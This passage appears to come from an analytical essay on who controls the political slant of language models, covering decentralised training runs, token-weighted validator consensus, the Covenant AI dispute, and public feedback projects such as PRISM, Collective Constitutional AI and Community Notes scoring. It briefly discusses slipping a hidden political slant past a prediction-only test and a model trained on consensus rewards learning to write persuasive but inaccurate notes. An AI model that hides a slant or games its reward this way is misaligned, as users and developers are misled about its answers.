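A run can have hundreds of contributors and still leave every decision about content to one team.

| Run | Who chose the text or tasks | What training rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | Prime Intellect | Answers with high automatic scores |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | Predicting web text, then imitating example conversations |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis | Predicting web text |
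| Orion-100B | Macrocosmos | Predicting web text |
| Teutonic I | Each participant | Predicting text better than the previous best model |
| Bittensor's Subnet 47 | The organisers | Correct results on tasks that a program can check |

None of these projects' descriptions includes a stage in which people compare answers. The closest is INTELLECT-2, in which over 800 machines generated answers for reinforcement learning, a program scored them, and Prime Intellect used the scores to update the model. The company started from QwQ-32B, a finished model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so any slant in that model predated the volunteers' work. *Bittensor Subnet 47* also starts from one of Alibaba's models and pays only for improvements that others can reproduce exactly.

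Covenant AI itself turned its base model into a chatbot after the network had finished its work. It trained the model to imitate public collections of conversations and instructions. Whoever wrote those conversations therefore influenced the chatbot's manner and opinions more than the 70 participants who supplied the computing.

Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I* describes a partial exception, a 70-day competition on Bittensor, from June to August 2026, to improve a 10-billion-parameter model. Participants repeatedly trained models to beat the current best version, and succeeded in 203 of 2,163 contests. TAO Daily, a news site about Bittensor, explains that participants could use whatever data and methods they liked, because only the prediction score counted.

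This gives participants real influence, but also lets them add a slant that the score would not reveal. Suppose 1% of the test text is political, and a slanted challenger's prediction error there is 5% higher. Its overall error rises by only 0.05%, which a small improvement on the other 99% would offset. The next participants would then build on the slanted version. There is no evidence that anyone did this, but a test of prediction alone would be unlikely to detect it.

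Spreading the computation wouldn't change the effect of biased ratings either. If 800 volunteers ran the training in the earlier rent control example, the ideal trained model would still give the slanted answer 88% of the time, because the comparisons and β would be the same.

### What token payments reward

Bittensor consists of separate projects called subnets, and the network continually creates new TAO and divides it among them. In each subnet, miners do the work and validators score it. Validators' scores count in proportion to their stake, the value of the tokens they or their backers have committed. A rule called Yuma Consensus turns the scores into payments. For each miner, it finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake support, and cuts any higher score down to that level. Validators whose scores it cuts can lose part of their own reward.

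The rule makes sense for measurable work. Validators who honestly measure how well a model predicts text should get similar results, so a score much higher than the rest probably comes from an error or from someone favouring a friend. On a political question, though, such a score may come from an honest difference of opinion.

Suppose a subnet pays people to judge which of two answers about rent control is fairer. Anna and Ben both read the answers carefully and choose different ones. Validators with 60% of the stake agree with Anna, and the rest agree with Ben.

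| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the 60% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Score from the 40% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Highest score with support from half the stake | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of pay from a simple weighted average | 56% | 44% |
| Share of pay under the consensus rule | 74% | 26% |

Ben earns about a third as much as Anna for equally careful work. With the validator penalty at full strength, the validators who agreed with Ben get 21% of the validators' rewards, although they hold 40% of the stake. They could get 40% by copying the majority's scores. Everyone in the minority therefore has a reason to misreport, as raters do when a vendor penalizes them for disagreeing with its answer key.

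Validators' votes are weighted by the money they have staked, so an investor who holds 60% of the stake decides the consensus even if 99 other validators disagree. An ordinary vendor's answer key may be just as one-sided, but a rater can at least find out which company wrote it.

Workers paid in tokens also risk the token losing value. TAO fell from $338 to around $262 in less than a day in April 2026. A rater who had earned $15 in TAO just before the fall would have been left with about $11.60. Companies that advertise token-paid rating as fairer or more accurate would need evidence from human judgements. The Bittensor runs described above don't provide it, because participants were paid for computing and measurable improvements rather than opinions.

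### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

Token networks can also depend on a few people. On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced on X that the company was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) quotes his statement, in which he called the promise that no single entity controls the network "a lie". Three people jointly manage the network's upgrades, but Dare claimed that one of Bittensor's founders, Jacob Steeves, effectively controlled this group and made changes whenever he chose. He also accused Steeves of suspending token payments to Covenant's subnets, removing the team's power to moderate its own channels, withdrawing support for its infrastructure, and timing token sales to pressure the company.

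Steeves replied the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions," he wrote, referring to the token payments. He said he had sold some of his holdings in Covenant's three subnets because they weren't running, and that this affected their payments as any holder's sale would. He put the amount sold at less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts he described as honest criticism, and said he didn't know what the complaint about infrastructure meant. He didn't respond to the claim that he controlled the upgrades.

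Other subnet owners defended Steeves. TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit* quotes one who said their project would never have existed without his support. The site argues that these owners had every commercial reason to stay neutral. But owners whose income depends on investment in their subnets also have a reason to stay on good terms with a prominent investor.

The published statements don't settle whether Steeves set out to punish Covenant, but part of Dare's complaint doesn't depend on his intent. The Blockworks filing confirms that only the three-member group can upgrade the blockchain, and that a single foundation runs the machines that keep it going. In June 2026 Steeves published a plan to decentralise the network fully by around December 2027, which implies that it wasn't fully decentralised yet. He also remained closely involved with Covenant's former subnet.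 TAO Daily quotes him asking people not to buy its token "while we sort this out".

Neither side accused the other of trying to change a model's politics. But if a large investor's trades can change a project's income, that investor could favour projects whose models give answers they like. The projects might then adapt to the investor's preferences, much as a company's staff may adapt to what its owner wants.

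### The case for open runs

The best argument for these projects is that outsiders can inspect them. Covenant AI published versions of its model from during and after pretraining, and the finished chatbot. A researcher could therefore trace a political slant stage by stage, which outsiders can't do for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The first version came out during training, so critics could have raised problems before training ended. Templar's *Checkpoint One*, from the Covenant team, adds that its system keeps time-stamped records of contributions.

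The records cover who supplied computing, but they don't fully identify the participants. Lidin and colleagues could say only that there were at least 70, because a blockchain identifier can change hands. The records also don't cover why the team chose one dataset over another.

People who dislike an open model can also change it. Covenant AI's licence lets anyone retrain Covenant-72B, and this doesn't require a worldwide network. Phan and colleagues used about 1,000 prompts to greatly change the political framing of a smaller open model. A conservative or socialist group could make its own version for a small fraction of the original cost, and the model would survive if Covenant AI closed or changed its views. Covenant AI's exit from Bittensor also shows that a developer can leave a network and take its model with it.

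Most of these benefits come from publishing the model and its data, not from spreading the computation across many owners. K2's developers trained the 65-billion-parameter model in an ordinary data centre and still published versions saved during training. A company could do the same and also publish its rating instructions. Outsiders would learn far more about political bias from these than from a list of GPU owners.

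Spreading the computation across many owners may also weaken outside control. Epoch AI notes that rules which rely on finding large data centres would not reach models trained over the internet. Rules on political neutrality or honest advertising have a similar problem if no company is clearly responsible for the model.

Some designs would even prevent contributors from taking the model with them when they leave. In Pluralis's system, each contributor holds only part of the model, and the company is developing a way to prevent anyone from extracting the full set of parameters. Avraham and colleagues argue that this would let contributors share in the model's earnings, which could pay for larger runs. Pluralis-8B itself is an open model. Under the planned design, though, a contributor who objected to a model's slant could withdraw their GPU but would have no complete copy to retrain.

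## Spreading the judging across a wider public

People who joined Covenant-72B or Pluralis-8B supplied computing power, but nobody asked them which answers were better. Other projects have put that question to volunteers, samples of several countries' populations, and members of the public who drafted principles for a model. Most of these projects used ordinary central computers. They included people a labelling vendor would not have hired, but in each project someone still chose the questions or decided which judgements counted.

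### Volunteers

According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), the German non-profit LAION started OpenAssistant in 2022 to collect feedback data that anyone could use. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) describe how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts, answered one another's prompts as if they were the chatbot, and ranked the answers. The project released 161,443 messages in 35 languages. It used a variant of Tideman's voting method to merge the rankings of volunteers who disagreed. In the earlier example with 100 raters, Tideman's method would choose A, which beats both other answers head to head, while an ordinary reward model prefers B.

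The volunteers were a rather narrow group. Of the 270 who answered a survey on the project's chat server, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. Only about 2% of volunteers replied, but active contributors were more likely to reply, so the figures may fairly describe the people who contributed most. A few very active users supplied a large share of the data. The dataset also contains a lot of Spanish, because well-known people in Spanish-speaking machine learning publicised the project.

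Volunteers earned points and places on a leaderboard instead of money. They received many of the points for writing an answer only if other volunteers ranked it highly, which gave them a reason to write what this mostly young and male group liked. The organisers' guidelines asked for polite, concise and safety-aware answers, and moderators could delete any message or everything a user had written. But the organisers published the guidelines, the data and the trained models together. Lambert says that no developer of an open model does this as of 2026.

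Reinforcement learning on the volunteers' rankings improved some test scores and lowered others. Kilcher and colleagues suspect this was partly because the volunteers had ranked answers written by people, whereas OpenAI's contractors had ranked answers from an earlier version of InstructGPT. Lambert similarly advises developers to collect comparisons of answers from the model they are training or a closely related one. A public dataset therefore becomes less useful as models change, and the public has to keep judging new answers to have lasting influence.

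### Broader samples

A project can recruit for breadth instead of waiting for volunteers. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers encouraged them to discuss values and controversial issues. They scored each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without instructions on what makes an answer good. The sample includes groups matched to the British and American censuses by age, ethnicity and gender. But everyone had to speak English, and the sample as a whole still has too many white, Western and educated people.

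Model rankings varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model rose seven places among participants from Africa, Llama's fell seven among those from Asia, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four among Americans. Some of this variation is probably noise, because random groups of 100 people also disagreed considerably about which of the top ten models was best.

Kirk and colleagues then tested how much it matters who chooses the model. They let random groups of 10 to 100 people pick the model they rated highest, and measured how well that choice suited everyone else. Smaller groups more often chose a model that suited the population badly. Groups of 100 men generally chose worse for the American population than mixed groups of 100. Groups of 100 white Americans chose slightly better for the population on average than representative groups did, but worse for people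 who weren't white.

No choice of panel would have satisfied everyone. When American participants saw the most popular model's answer beside three others, they chose it at most 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected from random choice, but they still preferred another model's answer more than half the time.

PRISM's participants were paid about £16,000 in total, at £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes each. That is a small fraction of the $500,000 Lambert gives for a smaller vendor contract, though PRISM has far fewer comparisons than a developer would usually buy. Cost is therefore a weak excuse for not consulting a broad sample, at least as a check on the paid raters.

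### Choosing from the answers on offer

Raters can only choose between the answers they see. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people want an answer that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If a model writes four secular answers, the choices of even a perfectly representative panel can't show the developer that many people would have preferred a religious one.

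Researchers at Meta found that this problem is common. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. The researchers had prepared three of the answers to reflect different values, using two scales from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from emphasizing physical and economic security to emphasizing self-expression.

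Opinions varied widely within all five countries. The 21 language models tested on the same prompts were much more alike, and their English answers almost always leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. The researchers calculate that these answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people. That figure leaves out all cases where someone chose the fourth answer, an ordinary reply from a Llama model, so it may understate how much people like the kind of answers models already give. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models shifted towards traditional answers in Hindi.

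When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Zhang and colleagues raised this to 60% by asking each model for four answers at once that "represent diverse values". They then tested whether training could move a model towards a given set of values, using an AI judge that always picked the answer closest to those values. Fine-tuning on ordinary sets of answers hardly changed the model, but when the sets were more varied, the judge preferred the retrained model's answers about 70–90% of the time.

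Meta used this method to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. A labelling company hired the participants at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree rather than rely on one person's judgment. Meta still chose the countries, many of the prompts and the model that wrote the answers. Even with the better method, the models the researchers tested left traditional values out of 40% of the sets on average.

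### Public drafting of principles

Members of the public can also write the rules instead of judging answers one by one. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults how an AI should behave. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements, and could add their own after casting 30 votes (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The researchers started the process with 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing principles.

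Participants contributed 1,127 statements, and moderators cut these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant. Polis then sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. Each statement received a score:

group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2

The score multiplies the two groups' agreement rates, so a statement scores 0.38 if 95% of one group and 40% of the other agree with it, and 0.74 if 86% of both agree. The researchers included statements that scored at least 0.723, which is equivalent to about 85% agreement in each group. They chose this cutoff because it produced the same number of ideas as Anthropic's own constitution. With three groups, the same cutoff would have required about 90% agreement in each, so changing the number of groups can by itself change which principles are included.

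*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring is stricter than majority rule, since the larger group can't outvote the smaller one. But the objection holds for minorities too small or scattered to form a group. A principle that matters only to deaf users, for example, would depend on other people's goodwill. In this case the public did approve a principle about adapting answers to people with disabilities, and Anthropic's constitution had no such principle.

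The researchers rewrote the statements as 75 instructions, such as to choose the most respectful response. They trained one model on these and another on Anthropic's constitution, with everything else the same, including the comparisons from paid raters that taught both models to be helpful. The model trained on the public's instructions showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did about equally well in mathematics and language. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. The public's model matched the opinions of every American political group slightly less well, probably because it more often declined to give political opinions.

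Much of the public's constitution is uncontroversial, such as the instruction to choose the response with "the most good qualities". The scoring dropped two opposing statements because neither had enough support in both groups. One put the common good ahead of individual rights, and the other put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The public therefore settled the questions it already agreed on and left the main political dispute to the model and its developer. The researchers also didn't ask participants what the model should do when two principles conflict. Even the principles that passed may have had little effect, since *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

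OpenAI tried a different procedure in 2025, after pilots with about 1,000 people had informed some changes to its Model Spec (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four answers to each one and explaining their choices. Researchers compared these rankings with those of GPT-5 Thinking, which they had instructed to apply the Model Spec. Where the rankings differed, researchers or a reasoning model drafted possible changes to the Spec.

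Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Some of the agreement may come from GPT-5 Thinking's training on human preferences, rather than from participants' support for the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges this, and says it didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

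OpenAI's staff then decided which proposals to accept. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company clarified its rule on political content for broad audiences but did not adopt proposals on tailored political content or erotica. OpenAI says its reviewers considered risks that the participants' answers couldn't reveal, such as mass manipulation under looser rules. This is a reasonable ground for a veto, because someone judging one persuasive letter has no reason to consider the effect of sending a million. But participants had no way to appeal, and OpenAI was judging proposals that would restrict or expand its own product.

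### Rewarding agreement between opposing camps

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. It publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula that its algorithm fits to the ratings:

rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

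Here μ is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful, and i(rater) is one rater's extra generosity. The product f(rater) × f(note) is the part of the rating due to a match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's. The remaining term, i(note), is the note's score. The algorithm estimates raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, so raters don't have to state their politics.

Suppose 80 raters belong to one camp, with f = 1, and 20 to the other, with f = −1. We set μ and the raters' generosity to zero to keep the arithmetic simple.

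| Note | Large camp finds it helpful | Small camp finds it helpful | Share of all raters | Score i(note) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.5 |
| Q | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.7 |

Note P wins an ordinary vote, but note Q scores higher because the formula attributes much of P's support to the larger camp's viewpoint. The idea is that partisans will approve almost anything that helps their side, so shared partisanship can't explain approval from both camps, and clear wording or a good source is a more likely reason.

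Li and colleagues, three of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose using such scores to train language models to write notes. A reward model would predict how different types of people would rate a note, and the developer would use the i(note) calculated from those predictions as the reward. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for training on scientific citations, but citations can all come from one camp. Li and colleagues present a research agenda and no trained model, so the method's effect on political answers is still unknown.

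Its weakness is that camps can agree on something false or reject something true. Suppose 95% of one camp but only 25% of the other accept that human activity causes most of the current global warming, while 80% of both accept that the climate has always changed. With the same simplified formula, the first claim scores 0.6 and the second 0.8. Both are true, but the second doesn't answer someone who asks why the planet is warming. If a developer used these scores as rewards with β at 0.1, and both answers were equally common before training, the ideal trained model would give the second 88% of the time. The gap would be wider under Anthropic's consensus formula, which would score the first claim 0.24 and the second 0.64.

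Li and colleagues warn that a model trained this way might write persuasive but inaccurate notes, or settle into a bland, inoffensive style. They suggest rewarding some originality, and having AI systems argue for and against a note so that raters notice errors. Neither measure would help much when one camp refuses to accept a fact. A developer would do better to check facts against evidence and use agreement between camps only for framing and questions of value, where common ground is a sensible aim.

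The scoring also gives people a new way to cheat. If ten members of the large camp first rate like the small camp for long enough, the algorithm will count them as members of the small camp. When they then approve note P, the small camp's apparent support rises from 2 out of 20 to 12 out of 30, and the note's score rises from 0.5 to 0.65. A developer can watch for sudden changes in how people rate, but probably can't remove every reward for misreporting, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem suggests.

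### Keeping the judgements with each group

Some groups will not hand over their judgements. A hospital may not want to share comparisons that contain patients' questions, and members of a persecuted religion may not want a company to keep a list of their opinions. Federated feedback training lets these groups take part while keeping their judgements private. Each group trains a copy of the reward model on its own comparisons and, as in DiLoCo, sends back only its changes to the model. The developer then averages the changes.

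This protects privacy, though not perfectly, because someone can sometimes infer details of the comparisons from the changes. The developer still decides how much weight each group's opinion gets, and that choice can determine which type of answer the reward model favours. Suppose one group has made 9,000 comparisons between answers of type A and type B and prefers A in 60% of them, while another has made 1,000 and prefers A in 20%. If the developer weights the groups by their number of comparisons, the trained reward model should favour A by about 56 to 44. If it weights them equally, the model should favour B by about 60 to 40.

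The secrecy also makes checking harder. OpenAssistant, PRISM and Community Alignment published their judgements, so anyone can look for careless or one-sided raters. In a federated scheme, the developer can't read the comparisons and has to trust each group to check its own members. A group that wanted to steer the model could train on invented comparisons. The developer could limit how far any one group can move the average, but this would also restrict a group that honestly holds an unusual view.

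### Separate models for different groups

A developer can also give each group its own model, or its own setting on a shared model, instead of looking for one answer. OpenAI says that in future work it could define several defaults that reflect different values. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) fits models to the norms of individual online communities, using signs of which replies their members accept.

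Giving each group its own model may help less than it sounds. In an earlier example, 70% of liberals and 40% of conservatives preferred answer A. If the two groups are equally large, a single model that gives A satisfies 55% of people. Separate models that give A to liberals and B to conservatives satisfy 65%, so more than a third of people still get the answer they like less. Real communities are also divided. When three experts on one Reddit community ranked the same replies for *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, their agreement was only 0.46, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Separate models for each country would have the same problem, because Zhang and colleagues found that opinions vary widely within countries.

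Separate models help when people want different things and nobody is wrong. A grieving religious user can get a prayer, and a grieving secular user can get practical advice. On political questions, however, each group might hear only its own side and take it for a neutral account. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT's answers moved slightly towards users' own parties when it had access to past conversations, and a setting built for conservatives or socialists could move them much further.

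Groups should be able to change a model's tone, examples and starting values, but not its facts. Conservative and socialist settings could then lead to different tax recommendations but the same estimate of what each policy would cost. Under either setting, the model should also give the best opposing argument when asked. Users should choose their own setting and be able to see which one they are using. If a company assigned settings by religion or postcode, many people would get the views of a group they disagree with.

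### Planning a scheme

The projects that collected judgements or principles from people divided control in different ways.

| Project | How people joined | Who wrote the questions | Who had the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Volunteered | Volunteers | Organisers and moderators |
| PRISM | Through Prolific, for £9 an hour | Participants | Whoever trains on the data |
| Community Alignment | Through a labelling company, for $28–90 an hour | Meta and participants | Whoever trains on the data |
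| Collective Constitutional AI | Through a survey company | Participants, after 21 examples from the researchers | The researchers |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | Recruited by OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's reviewers |

Anyone planning a new scheme should first decide who will recruit the participants. An independent survey organisation is a better choice than the developer, which might be tempted to screen out awkward ones. Even sensible screening changes the result. Anthropic's project, for example, excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, although they too will be affected by it. The organisers should publish whom they invited and how many refused, because those who refuse may have different views from those who take part.

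An open scheme also needs protection against people who open many accounts. Limiting the number of judgements per person would have reduced the influence of OpenAssistant's most active volunteers, but people with several accounts could get around such a limit. Preventing this usually means checking identities and giving up some privacy. Selling votes for tokens would be worse, since the richest participants could buy many votes within the rules.

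Participants should be paid for their time, not for matching other people's answers. Unpaid schemes mostly attract enthusiasts, and people with two jobs or small children are unlikely to rank chatbot answers without pay. The organisers still need repeated tasks and factual checks to catch people who hurry.

Who chooses the questions matters as much as who judges the answers. A developer worried about complaints could fill a survey with questions about recipes and travel plans, then report broad public satisfaction. To prevent this, organisers could let people from opposing camps each write a share of the prompts and check that the answers on offer include one they would accept. This check should happen before the vote, because voters can only choose from the answers they are given.

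Someone has to be able to overrule the public, if only because a majority might ask for something illegal or dangerous. The developer should state the grounds for doing so in advance, publish every proposal it rejects with its reasons, and show participants the final wording before training on it. An outside panel could hear appeals, since otherwise a company can consult thousands of people and still adopt only the proposals it already liked.
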